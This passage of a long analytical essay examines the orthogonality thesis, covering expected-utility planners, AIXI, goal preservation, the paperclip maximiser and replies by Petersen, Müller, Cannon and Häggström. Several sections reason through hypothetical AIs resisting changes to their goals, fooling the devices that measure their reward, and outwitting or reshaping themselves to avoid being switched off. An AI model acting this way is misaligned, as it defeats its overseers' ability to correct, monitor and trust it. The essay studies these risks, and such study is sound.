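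Natural selection involves no such list. Any heritable trait that kept the number of adults down would have worked, and cannibalism could evolve easily. *Cannibalism in invasive, native and biocontrol populations of the harlequin ladybird* mentions experiments in which researchers quickly bred strains of this same beetle with different levels of cannibalism.

Yudkowsky calls the result massively obvious in retrospect, which is a reason to be somewhat cautious about what it proves. Wynne-Edwards and the others were making a claim about wild animals, not predicting the outcome of Wade's experiment. The higher rate of cannibalism also doesn't rule out that the beetles bred more slowly.

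Restraint does sometimes evolve. Goldsby and colleagues studied 400 groups of digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. A program ran faster if it performed certain logical operations, and some operations increased its speed more than others. Between groups, the researchers favoured those whose members performed the widest variety of operations. In groups made up of several family lines, the lines performing the operations that increased speed most evolved to limit their own reproduction, which let the other lines survive. So an attractive answer is sometimes right, but finding it attractive is not evidence that it is.

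The beetle case is evidence about the people making the prediction. It isn't evidence about what a clever machine would want, because natural selection is not a mind. Miles's viewers were also making a prediction when they said that a truly intelligent machine would choose a better goal than stamps, and they presumably had in mind goals that they themselves would like. They could still be right, but they need a reason to expect those goals that would hold even if they found them repulsive.

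### The cold, literal machine

People who have learned not to expect human feelings in a machine often expect it to be cold, rigid and literal instead. Yudkowsky and Soares call this mistake mechanomorphism, as opposed to anthropomorphism, the habit of treating non-human things as human.

In 1989 an interviewer asked Garry Kasparov whether a computer would ever be world champion. He called the idea ridiculous, because a machine would always lack intuition and imagination. In February 1996, in their first game, an early version of Deep Blue offered him a pawn for no immediate return. He wrote afterwards that it was "a wonderful and extremely human move", and that he had believed no computer would ever make it. Deep Blue had found it by searching through enormous numbers of continuations. Kasparov had based his idea of a machine on his own way of thinking, assuming it would play like a person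 without the inspired moves.

The same assumption leads people to think that a machine without human emotions would be severely limited. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from If Anyone Builds It, considers the claim that an AI without curiosity would never learn anything new. People investigate things because they enjoy it, but investigation is useful because information often helps later, sometimes in ways nobody could have foreseen. A planner can estimate that usefulness without enjoying anything. It might always look into a strange squawking in the bathroom, and look into an odd patch of soil only when that takes little effort, because such things have mattered before.

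An agent need not share human boredom either. If it wanted the tastiest possible cheesecake, it could try a vast number of recipes and then eat the best one for ever, knowing that a person would find this unbearable. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind could work this way, but say they aren't predicting that the first superintelligence will.

Mechanomorphism about goals produces the familiar story in which an AI follows its instructions until everyone is dead, never realising that its makers wanted something else. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this story, though they agree with its ending. They expect a machine that is good at predicting the world to know what its operators meant, but worry that it wouldn't care. They also reject the idea that AIs will turn on humanity out of resentment at working without pay, because it assumes a human sense of fairness. In their view, the film *The Matrix*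 makes both mistakes by portraying its machines as cold and logical, yet disgusted by how emotional people are.

### What ignorance does and does not allow

A critic may fairly say that the case against projecting our own reasoning onto an AI also counts against pessimists. If an advanced AI would be like neither a person nor a runaway lawnmower, how can anyone know that its goals will be bad?

Conitzer, who is no optimist, gives this objection some force in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* He imagines ants that have somehow got humans to serve them, and humans who take deep satisfaction in killing anteaters near the colonies. The humans set up enormous farms so that they have anteaters to release and spear beside the ants. The ants could not have predicted this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because they have no concept of a farm. Conitzer remarks that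 stories about AI going wrong usually describe things people could have anticipated, such as a machine that turns everything into paperclips. A real superintelligence might have options that fit no human concept. If he is right, the particular disasters people describe are probably not the ones to expect, whatever one thinks of the general danger.

If we stop projecting our own reasoning onto a machine, we have one less reason to expect it to want sensible things, but that doesn't give us a reason to expect it to want terrible ones. Some people try to supply one by arguing that very few of the countless possible goals leave room for human beings, so a machine's goal will almost certainly be a bad one.

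That treats goals like moves in a chess game. Someone who knows nothing about chess can give each of Deep Blue's 20 legal moves a probability of 5 per cent, and Arbital points out that over many moves these probabilities are bound to be well calibrated. But the rules of chess supply the list of moves, and there is no such list of goals. Wanting paperclips could count as one goal, or as a million goals that differ in the size of the clip, and the probabilities change accordingly. Developers also train systems in particular ways, which makes some goals much more likely than others. It may be better not to assign a probability. Anthony argues in *Should you go with your best guess*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that rationality doesn't require a definite probability when the evidence is too thin to support one.

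One can sometimes recognise what an agent is doing without knowing its goals. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. Anyone who examined it could tell that it moves energy around efficiently, even without knowing what the energy is for. This is the idea behind instrumental convergence, though Tarsney's results, described earlier, limit how much one can conclude from it.

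One can also study how the system works. A biologist could have thought of cannibalism without imagining life as a beetle, by asking which traits vary among flour beetles and would lower the number of adults. Kasparov did something like this in 1996. After losing the first game, he worked out Deep Blue's priorities, avoided giving it any definite goal to work toward, and won the match. He concluded that he had a few years left as champion. An upgraded Deep Blue beat him the next year, so what one learns about a machine may not hold for its successor.

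### Minds that learned from people

Studying how language models work leads back to people, because the models are first trained to predict human writing. It is easier to predict a person's next sentence if you keep track of what that person believes, wants and is annoyed about. Deep Blue and AlphaZero had no comparable need to learn human psychology. A critic might say that the warnings against projection come from chess programs and insects, and that projection should work for language models.

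This is surely right in part. Yudkowsky and Soares partly concede it when they say that language models may get "instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal values just like humans did". They mean that a model can come to value for its own sake something that was useful only as a means, as people do with finding things out. They still expect a superintelligence to have no particular attachment to human-like curiosity.

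But a model that has learned from everybody's writing has learned from swindlers as well as honest people. We can use our own reasoning to predict how a swindler would probably continue a conversation, but we can't tell from this whether the model will act like one, just as we can't tell from a convincing murderer in a novel whether the novelist is dangerous. We can also predict what a model writes and still be wrong about how it works. Most people would have guessed that Claude 3.5 Haiku would explain its sum by saying it carried the one. It did, but it had added the numbers in another way.

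After training models to imitate text, developers also train them further, often by rewarding results. Wade's beetles are a closer comparison for this later training, because it strengthens whatever raises the score, including methods that no person would have thought of or approved. Projecting one's own reasoning is therefore likely to predict a language model's behaviour better than it predicted Deep Blue's, but less well the more that behaviour comes from rewarding results. People can at least check their guesses against what the models do, which the pulp illustrators could not do with their monsters.

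## A planner with a replaceable goal

One can defend the orthogonality thesis by describing a planner in full and checking whether the design works with any goal. This doesn't require guessing what any mind would want. Hay's stamp collector was an argument of this kind, and a general version needs only one formula.

The standard rule in decision theory is to choose the action with the highest expected utility. A utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome, and an expected utility is the average of those numbers, with likelier outcomes counting for more. The planner picks the action a for which

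EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

is highest. Here o is a possible outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent does a, and U(o) is its utility. The sign Σ means that one works out the product for every possible outcome and adds up the results.

The predictions, P, and the utilities, U, enter the formula separately. To get P right, the planner needs the same knowledge of how the world works whatever it values. A programmer could therefore replace U without changing P or the instruction to pick the highest total. In the draft of *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong describes the utility function as "packaged neatly and separately from the intelligence module".

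He thinks the orthogonality thesis is trivially true for a machine with this design. But this requires the utility function to be a working part of the program. Economists often use a utility function only to summarise the preferences a person already has, and editing that summary would not change the preferences.

### Paperclips and hospital beds

Suppose two machines have the same model of the world and the same planning procedure, but different utilities. One assigns a value of 1 to each paperclip and 0 to everything else. The other assigns 1 to each hospital bed and 0 to everything else. Both can choose between two plans. Plan A yields 900 paperclips with probability 0.9, and otherwise nothing. Plan B yields 100 paperclips for certain, and 40 beds with probability 0.8.

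For the clip machine, plan A is worth 0.9 × 900 = 810 and plan B is worth 100, so it chooses A. For the bed machine, A is worth 0 and B is worth 0.8 × 40 = 32, so it chooses B. Both machines use all the same facts and probabilities.

Both machines now get a better planner, which finds two plans that the old one missed. Plan C yields 5,000 paperclips and no beds, and plan D yields 300 beds and no paperclips.

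| Plan | Expected paperclips | Expected beds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 810 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 32 |
| C | 5,000 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 300 |

After the improvement, the clip machine switches from A to C, and the bed machine switches from B to D. The bed machine used to make 100 paperclips as well as beds, and now it makes no paperclips. If the clip machine had let the bed machine choose for it, it would have ended up with 710 fewer paperclips before the improvement and 5,000 fewer now. If the bed machine had let the clip machine choose, it would have ended up with 32 fewer beds before and 300 fewer now.

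This depends on the numbers. If the better planner had also found a plan that yields 6,000 paperclips and 400 beds, both machines would have chosen it. Greater skill leads agents to choose different plans when their goals require the same limited steel or money and the planner is good enough to use all of it.

A third machine values a bed as much as 20 paperclips. With the old planner it scores A at 810 and B at 100 + (20 × 32) = 740, so it makes paperclips and no beds. With the better planner it scores C at 5,000 and D at 20 × 300 = 6,000, so it stops making paperclips and equips hospitals. Its goal has not changed, though an observer might conclude that it had become clever enough to care about patients. Better behaviour from a more capable system therefore does not by itself show that the system's values have improved.

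### AIXI

The example started with known probabilities, though finding them is most of the work. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that can learn these probabilities in any environment a computer program could produce.

At each step AIXI receives an observation and a numerical reward. It considers every program that could have produced everything it has observed so far, and weights each one by its length. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about a millionth. AIXI uses the weighted programs to predict what would follow from each action, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it also acts as well as it can afterwards.

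According to Armstrong in *General purpose intelligence*, AIXI is in theory the best possible maximiser of rewards, up to a finite constant, and it works with any reward signal. If it is rewarded for paperclips, it will be superb at getting those rewards.

No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs and identify the ones that run forever without producing anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish. A faster computer could only approximate AIXI better. One computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs up to a certain length and running time, but even that needs an impractical amount of computing.

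AIXI's goal is also harder to replace than it looks, because the reward is one of its inputs. Arbital points out that AIXItl can care only about its own sensory data, and that it would be hard to rework the design to care about something in the outside world, such as creating massive diamonds. Someone who wants paperclips has to connect AIXI to a device that counts them, and AIXI could get just as much reward by fooling the device. Armstrong acknowledges that measuring a goal raises subtle problems but sets them aside.

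Christiano suspects this limit might apply more widely. According to Arbital, he sees some real chance that powerful systems can stably hold only certain kinds of goals, perhaps because training can properly supervise only goals about sensory data. Human welfare might well be among the excluded goals, because it is not a fact about a machine's inputs.

### From AIXI to machines that could exist

Armstrong argues that an AI with an arbitrary goal is possible by imagining an impossible agent that designs one. This super-agent is like AIXI, with all its impractical resources, and its goal is to have as many paperclips as possible in our world. If its task were to design and train an AI that obeys the laws of physics and will achieve that goal, it would design the most effective one there could be. That AI can exist even though its designer can't, just as a chess move can be legal even if nobody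 is good enough to find it.

Anyone who denies that a highly intelligent AI could pursue a particular goal, which Armstrong calls G, must believe that a designer with unlimited intelligence and time would fail to build it. They must believe that a human society would also fail after a million years of work, even if a powerful being had credibly promised to reward success, destroy everyone if they failed, and never run the AI. They must also believe that neither training by reward nor evolution could produce the AI, and that a rich, highly motivated society could not achieve G by its own efforts. Armstrong thinks this last claim contradicts everything we know about human nature.

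The super-agent contributes less to this argument than it seems to. It would design the best paperclip maker that physics allows, but that machine might not be very intelligent if every machine above a certain level of intelligence drops the goal of making paperclips. Armstrong himself says that most of the items on his list follow from the first, which is that no efficient real-world algorithm with goal G can exist, and that they illustrate how strong this claim is. The list does clarify the critic's task, which is to identify an obstacle that would defeat every designer, including those who know about it and are trying to get around it.

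The point about human society has more evidence, because people pursue goals they find pointless when someone pays or threatens them. Armstrong writes that if someone held a gun to your head, you would work hard at whatever they wanted and be no less intelligent for it. He proposes combining the gunman and the person threatened in one machine. One part is a capable planner whose main goal is to survive. The other is a simple routine that measures progress towards G and erases the planner if there isn't enough. Together they form an intelligent agent that pursues G.

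This design works only for goals that a simple routine can measure, and the planner has as much reason to make the routine give a false reading as to achieve the goal. Armstrong expects that a human-like planner would soon adopt the goal as its own, as hostages sometimes come to side with their captors. This comparison with humans is a weak basis for predicting what a very different mind would do.

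His argument about oracles is better, and it needs neither threats nor an impossible designer. An oracle here is a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world, such as what a decision would lead to. Suppose an AI of merely human ability, with goal G, can consult the oracle. It asks what each of its options would lead to and picks the one that best serves G. In the paperclip example, the oracle would supply the table, and the other AI would only have to read down one column. Together they form a superintelligent agent with goal G. Any superintelligence has to predict the consequences of its actions anyway, so a critic must explain why agents with some goals could have this skill and agents with other goals could not.

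A critic could answer that the oracle may refuse to help, or give misleading answers, because it has goals of its own. That is a serious practical worry, but it doesn't help the critic much, because people who expect intelligence to bring good values don't expect a superintelligence to mislead people for its own ends.

### Why the planner keeps its goal

Suppose the clip machine can rewrite its own program, as a programmer can, and is considering whether to adopt the bed goal. Only plans A and B are available. It predicts that with the bed goal it would choose plan B, which yields 100 paperclips. If it keeps its present goal, it will choose plan A, which it expects to yield 810. It still has the paperclip goal when it compares these outcomes, so it prefers 810 paperclips and declines the change.

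The machine may know that it would be satisfied with the change afterwards, but that satisfaction would come from beds, which add nothing to the score it uses to decide. With plans C and D available, it would score accepting the change at 0 and refusing it at 5,000, so the better planner has even more reason to refuse.

Arbital gives the example of a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he foresees the murders and is against them now. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) applies the same reasoning to a machine that considers switching from paperclips to thumbtacks.

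The reasoning extends to machines that design other machines. Armstrong argues that designers with goal G would use every method they know to stop their creation's goal from drifting. He adds that even if designers usually fail to give their creations the goal they intend, this is no reason to expect the creations to end up with the same few goals, since those goals could just as easily vary widely.

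One apparent exception is a machine that stops pursuing its goal and changes the record of its progress instead. The clip machine, for example, might keep a running total in its memory and discover that it can write in a larger number. Miller and colleagues argue that this machine still has its original goal, which was always to raise the number, and that its designers were mistaken about what the goal was.

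Other exceptions are real, and arise when other agents can see what a machine wants. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions an agent that might want to change its goals so that it always honours contracts. In the paperclip example, suppose a hospital owns all the steel and will supply it only to a machine it can see wants beds. Judged by its current goal, the paperclip machine should adopt the bed goal, because it will then choose plan B and make 100 paperclips instead of none.

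Miller and colleagues set out three conditions that are likely to cover most such cases. The machine must expect the change to advance its old goal, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to observe at least part of its goal. In their story, a paperclip maximiser realises that its programmers are likely to switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would know it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its goal to give their wishes the same weight as paperclips, and later adds human flourishing.

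How much a machine would change its goal depends on the competition it faces. A machine much more powerful than everyone else has no reason to change it. One with a few strong rivals would probably make some changes. If many equals competed ruthlessly, Miller and colleagues think the survivors might all end up with nearly the same goal, one suited to survival.

They regard these cases as violations of the orthogonality thesis, because a machine's intelligence affects which goal it ends up with. But they distinguish two versions of the thesis. In the strong version, more or less any goal can go with more or less any level of intelligence in every environment, while the weak version requires only that each combination be possible in some environment. Their cases count only against the strong version, and they accept that an AI could have a goal that seems pointless to humans.

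The machine in the story changes its goal because people can hurt it, not because it discovers that paperclips are stupid. But the change is genuine, so when the machine later becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. Miles's viewers can take a little comfort from this, but the outcome depends on people being able to tell a real change from a fake one while they can still switch the machine off.

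### Making titanium cubes without pay

The planner's design shows that its utilities are replaceable, but it doesn't show that an efficient machine with strange utilities is as easy to make as one with sensible utilities. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of titanium cubes in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to argue that it is as easy, which is the no-extra-difficulty claim.

A mind that could make tiny titanium cubes very efficiently if somebody paid it enough must be able to work out which actions lead to the most cubes. A second mind could have those same calculations connected directly to its actions, so that it does whatever leads to the most cubes. The second mind needs no extra ability, and it is simpler in one respect, because it doesn't have to think about what to do with the money.

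A planner whose goal is to make cubes could calculate how boring human beings find them, but the result would have no effect on what it does. It will carry on with its current activity unless another would produce as many cubes. Similarly, a person who has to sell cubes to feed a family may well realise that they are boring, but will keep selling them unless other work pays equally well.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that one can connect the calculations to a new goal and change nothing else. A person who makes cubes for money is also curious, takes pride in good work and worries about looking foolish, and all of this may improve the calculations. But a planner can estimate how useful research will be without being curious, and Arbital adds that anyone who expects a paperclip maximiser to do too little research is claiming to know a better way of making paperclips than the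 machine does. This reply is convincing for a machine that is already excellent at such estimates, but less so for one with limited time, which can't work out the value of every possible line of thought and may need something like curiosity as a shortcut.

According to Arbital, the claim would be wrong if it were harder for a machine to make sure that it keeps pursuing paperclips than to make sure that it keeps being nice to all sapient life. Mathematicians have designed agents that can reason about their own successors, and these designs accept any utility function. But Arbital reports that as of early 2017, the computing time they needed was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they reasoned about. For example, 2 to the power of 2ⁿ has 309 digits when n is only 10. The designs show that a machine can reflect on itself and keep an arbitrary goal, but they are much too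 slow to show what an efficient machine would be like.

A sceptic might say that arguments like these prove too much, because one could use them to show that a brilliant machine might believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Arbital concedes that the comparison works against the crudest argument for the thesis, which is that there are so many possible minds that some must want paperclips. It works less well against the planner. A false belief about arithmetic damages P. A clip machine that held it would miscount its boxes, order the wrong amount of steel and make fewer paperclips, so it would have reason by its own standard to correct the mistake. Replacing paperclips with beds in U makes no prediction any worse. (Whether reason could show that a utility is itself mistaken is a further question, and the planner's design doesn't answer it.)

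### Goals that do not fit the formula

Armstrong says the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. Like Bostrom, he makes exceptions for goals that are too complex for the agent, such as one that takes twenty years to check, and for goals that undermine the agent's intelligence.

A goal can undermine intelligence indirectly, as when an agent wants to impress people who wish it were less efficient. Armstrong's most exotic example uses Gödel's theorem, which says that any consistent system of reasoning that can handle arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. An agent could want to prove the statement that a more intelligent version of itself would be unable to prove, and becoming more intelligent would not help it do so. *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018) includes self-referential contradictions of this general kind among four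 possible weaknesses of the theory.

Some goals are impossible for any agent, such as Arbital's example of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. No payment would help anyone achieve that, so its impossibility is not evidence that unpaid agents face a special difficulty.

A different problem is that utilities are ordinary numbers, which Samuel Alexander argues in *The Archimedean trap* (2020) cannot accurately measure everything an agent might have to value. Suppose a machine values all paperclips equally but would not give up one hospital bed for any number of them. If each paperclip counts as 1, a bed must count as more than any number of paperclips. No ordinary number is that large, because enough ones will always add up to more than it.

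He is criticizing traditional reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards. He thinks an AI with general intelligence should easily handle tasks with rewards of this other kind, and concludes that the traditional method will probably not produce one. He also suggests two ways to change the method to remove the obstacle. The expected-utility formula has the same problem, since it cannot accurately represent the goal of putting beds before paperclips. But one can repair the planner by having it compare expected beds first and use paperclips only to break ties. This changes how the planner ranks its options, and there is no obvious reason why it would predict less well.

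### Networks without a separate goal

For present-day AI, the most important objection is that nobody builds it this way. Armstrong notes that neural networks, evolved programs and humans have no clear, separate utility function. When developers train a network, they adjust its internal numbers until its outputs score well. They don't write down P or U, and the finished network may not contain either as a distinct part. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* makes a similar point about living things.

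AlphaZero is a partial example of such a mixture. Its network gives each chess position a number that predicts the result when both sides are trying to win, so the goal has shaped the prediction. Telling AlphaZero to prefer low numbers wouldn't make it an expert at a version of chess in which the aim is to lose all one's pieces. It would have to train again. But the goal could be replaced before training, and DeepMind used the same learning method to produce separate programs for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi.

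This doesn't affect the possibility claim, since a machine with separate parts could still exist. Trained networks may also still have goals. By Armstrong's informal test, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. If a network ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, ice cream is presumably among its goals, wherever in the network that goal may be. But the no-extra-difficulty claim becomes harder to defend for networks. If a system's knowledge developed around one goal, it might lose some of that knowledge when given another, and only experiments can show how much.

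The orthogonality thesis is that high intelligence can be combined with odd goals, but its name can suggest a stronger claim. According to the forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, many people take "orthogonal" to mean "not correlated", which is a much stronger claim. According to the post, Armstrong's paper has the same ambiguity. Armstrong says in the paper that his results don't prove the thesis for agents people could build, though he thinks they make it more likely. He also expects the first AIs to come from particular teams whose methods will probably focus on a narrow range of goals. For those teams, the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence alone will not guarantee good goals.

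A commenter on another forum post, *Orthogonality is expensive*, objects to how the thesis is used by people who imagine a dumb AI with a silly goal becoming enormously more intelligent and keeping that goal. A brilliant machine could have a silly goal, but this doesn't show that a dumb machine's goal would survive the improvement.

Goal preservation applies only to a machine that can foresee a change to its goal and prevent it, so it does not fill the gap. A weak network in training can do neither. Its developers keep adjusting it regardless of its current goal, and they may replace that goal many times without meaning to. A system that reasons like the clip machine protects only the goal it has when it first becomes able to resist changes, and training determines that goal.

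## The paperclip maximiser: would reflection change its goal?

In the thought experiment known as the paperclip maximiser, a paperclip company builds the first superintelligent machine and gives it the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The machine has nothing against people, but their bodies, cities and farmland contain matter it could use, and they would switch it off if they understood its plans. It therefore outwits them and turns everything within reach into paperclips. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, traces the thought experiment to a 2003 paper by Bostrom.

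The paperclip example would work with any pointless goal. When Bostrom used it in 2012, he also gave the example of a machine that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He thinks a machine with a simple goal like these would be easier to build than one with human-like values.

Miles's viewers made the obvious objection that a machine cleverer than people should also be better at ethics. On their view, most people can see that turning everyone into paperclips would be wrong, so a superintelligence would see it too and stop. The clip machine that refused to adopt the bed goal doesn't answer this objection. It refused because it scored both goals by how many paperclips they would produce, and the objectors think a truly intelligent mind would notice that paperclips are the wrong thing to count.

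### From knowing to wanting

The objection moves from what the machine would realise to what it would do. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that reasoning alone cannot take anyone from one to the other, because beliefs, including beliefs about what is good, lead to action only in someone who already has a suitable desire. A woman who learns that the last train leaves at six will hurry if she wants to catch it. She may want to catch it because her sister is ill, and if you ask why that matters, she will soon run out of reasons and say that she just cares about her sister. Reasoning might show her that the train leaves at seven, or that her sister has recovered. On Hume's view, it could not have made her care about her sister, and it could not make a paperclip maximiser care about human beings.

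Many philosophers reject this view, so Bostrom gives them other arguments for the orthogonality thesis. Even if some beliefs can motivate people by themselves, a machine's standing desire for paperclips might be strong enough to override them, as a smoker's craving can override her belief that she ought to quit. Or a machine might reach any level of intelligence without forming the beliefs that have this power. Or engineers might build a system in which nothing corresponds to a human belief or desire, so theories about how the two interact would not apply to it.

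He also considers the possibility that there are objective moral facts and that anyone who fully understood them would have to act on them. Even then, a machine could plan faultlessly and still lack whatever faculty that understanding requires. He treats Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays in the same way.

The argument from an overriding desire seems the strongest, because it is compatible with nearly everything the critics claim and requires only that the machine want paperclips more. The suggestion about alien systems relies on a design it doesn't provide. The other arguments work only if moral understanding can be separated from a mind's other abilities, which the critics deny.

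The objection defeats the thesis only if three claims are all true. The first is moral realism, the view that there are moral truths, which the machine could then find. The second is motivational internalism, the view that judging something right brings a motive to do it. The third is that intelligence is broad enough to include the ability to discover moral truths, so that no machine could be superintelligent without it.

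| Moral realism | Internalism | Broad intelligence | Would the thesis fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Yes | Yes, if the moral motive is strong enough to win |
| True | True | No | No. A superb planner might never find out what is right |
| True | False | Yes | No. The machine could know what is right and go on making paperclips |
| False | True | Yes | No. There is no moral truth that every clever mind would reach |
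| At most one of the three holds | | | No |

### What counts as a paperclip?

Petersen tries to bring ethics into the machine without assuming that moral truths motivate anyone. He begins with the goal, which is much vaguer than it sounds. It is unclear whether staples count as paperclips, or whether a paperclip still counts if it is 20 nanometres long, if it is so flimsy that it would snap at once, or if it could never hold paper because the machine has turned all the paper and all the office workers into more paperclips. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the maximiser is much less frightening. No programmer could settle every such question in advance, so Petersen concludes that the machine will have to learn what its final goal is.

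It is hard to see how anything could learn a final goal. Learning means correcting mistakes, which requires a standard to judge them by. If the machine corrects its paperclip goal by some standard, then meeting that standard was already its real final goal. Without a standard, it is only changing its goal at random. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma.

Petersen answers this by looking at how people revise their goals. When Ebenezer Scrooge comes to prefer good cheer to money, one can say that he always wanted happiness and has found a better way to get it. But "happiness" is so vague that working out what it consists of is much the same task as working out how to achieve it. People make vague goals more definite by fitting them together with their other goals and their beliefs about the world. Petersen thinks this standard, coherence, is substantial enough to guide learning but too formal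 to count as a goal.

Coherence alone doesn't make anyone good, although some Kantian philosophers argue that it does. Petersen cites Allan Gibbard's reply that someone like Caligula could coherently try to maximise suffering, so Petersen adds claims about what a machine would have to believe about itself.

A coherent agent needs to cooperate with its own future self, and Parfit's man is bad at this. In the philosopher Sharon Street's version, a woman called Hortense schedules a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital. But on Tuesday she will know every detail of the plot. Petersen concludes from this that she is a bad planner, contrary to what Bostrom says about such people.

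Software can split or copy itself, so a machine making long-term plans can't sharply separate its future self from a descendant that shares its goal. Petersen then applies the same idea to the past. If the machine's successors will continue its project, the machine is continuing the project of its predecessors, including its human designers. To find out what its goal really is, it should ask why they wanted paperclips, and it will learn that they wanted to clip paper.

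Even if the designer was a mad scientist who wanted to turn everyone into paperclips, she had predecessors too, and the machine will find no sharp line between her goals and those of other people. It will therefore try to make everybody's goals cohere, which Petersen says is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

Petersen's step from successors to predecessors is the hardest to accept, and he acknowledges adding it to ideas he found in Bostrom. A farmer may do all he can to ensure that his grandchildren keep the farm going without feeling bound by his own grandfather's wishes for it. The machine cares about its successors because they will serve its goal, and that gives it no reason to serve its predecessors' goals. Its designers' intentions would tell it how to fill in a vague goal only if it already aimed to do what they meant.

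A machine might also settle the unclear details of its goal without any ethical thought. Training could leave it disposed to count very small paperclips as paperclips, just as most people count penguins as birds without having reasoned about it.

Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. His argument has roughly six steps, and if each had an 80 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all six were right would be about 26 per cent. He also allows that a machine may not need to learn a very simple goal. If somebody could specify the alloy, shape and size of a paperclip precisely, and a machine with that goal could become superintelligent, he thinks we would still be in serious trouble.

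### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon object to a common argument that AI might end humanity. The argument combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The claim about losing control concerns general intelligence, meaning the kind humans have but more of it, while the orthogonality thesis concerns only instrumental intelligence.

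If both premises are about general intelligence, they think the orthogonality thesis looks false, because people have general intelligence and do reconsider their goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see it as a waste of a life. If both are about instrumental intelligence, they doubt the machine would go beyond its assigned task and become a threat.

Müller and Cannon compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier and a general. The soldier finds good ways to carry out his orders, while the general has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine that can rethink a problem in this way would question everything except its final goal.

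But the general abandons the battle because she still wants to win the war, so she is a good example of an agent that changes its plans while keeping its final goal. The adult who lets a child win a game is a better example of reflection changing a goal, though the adult presumably cared about the child's happiness before the game began.

Müller and Cannon also imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo. Defenders of the risk argument suppose that this machine could think "I can win if I pay the human a bribe", and so decide to rob a bank. Müller and Cannon ask why it could not equally well think that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that it could, since a superintelligence can consider anything people can, but that whether it would accept the thought depends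 on whether the thought is true. People can likewise consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, but the cleverer they are, the less likely they are to believe it.

Häggström then argues that the thought about promises is false for this machine, because by its standard "better" means winning more games of Go. This seems too quick, because a machine that understands English knows that people don't use "better" to mean that. It could agree that keeping promises is better in the ordinary sense, and still not care. Häggström's own example of the Ten Commandments illustrates this. The machine can work out that killing everyone would break more of the commandments than sparing them, and then kill everyone anyway because it cares about Go, not the commandments.

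He considers four ways in which a superintelligence might keep a strange goal. It might be unable to reflect on its final goal, be able to reflect but never do so, reflect without revising the goal, or revise the goal without acting on the new one. He rules out the first because a superintelligence can do whatever people can, and the last because a machine's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He expects it to reflect sometimes, though nobody knows how often, but hardly ever to revise its goal, because it would judge any new goal by the old one.

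Häggström allows exceptions in cases like those of Miller and colleagues, where other agents give the machine a reason to change its goal. A stronger AI that wants to preserve ecosystems might offer to build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser adopts its goal, and threaten to destroy the maximiser if it refuses. The maximiser would accept for the sake of the paperclips, so even this reflection is instrumental. Häggström would count all intelligence as instrumental until someone produces a clear exception.

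The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't look beyond paperclips and see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a better one. He now admits that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which is what Lindenfors was questioning.

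Häggström also suggests that people change their goals so readily because they are confused about what they want. He thinks the nearest human equivalent to a paperclip maximiser's dedication is that of a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next shot. Addicts illustrate Bostrom's overriding desire well, since a man can rob his mother while knowing that it is wrong. But many addicts also wish they didn't want heroin, which suggests that people can judge even their strongest desires by something else they care about. A machine that cared only about paperclips would have nothing else by which to judge that desire.

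### Few resting points or many

Häggström, crediting Armstrong, pictures a machine that revises its goal as moving through the space of all possible goals, and asks where it could stop. If the orthogonality thesis is true, it could stop at almost any goal, but if every superintelligence discovers and obeys the true morality, it could stop at only one.

There could also be a moderate number of resting points. A machine's final goal would then depend on where it started, much as the lake a raindrop reaches depends on the valley it falls in. Its builders could not freely choose its final goal, but they could try to find out which resting points are good and start the machine where it would reach one of them. This middle possibility deserves more attention than it gets, because most of the arguments on either side are about the extremes. Nobody has worked out where the resting points are, though,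 and their number may depend on how people build the machine. The machine might also never settle on a goal.

Häggström calls the conditions that would leave only one resting point the "Moral Realism Tall Order". They correspond to the top row of the table and include a form of internalism strong enough to compel action. He doubts that they can be met but thinks it would be wrong to give them a probability of zero, so the possibility lowers his estimate of the danger without removing it.

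### Knowing ethics and caring about it

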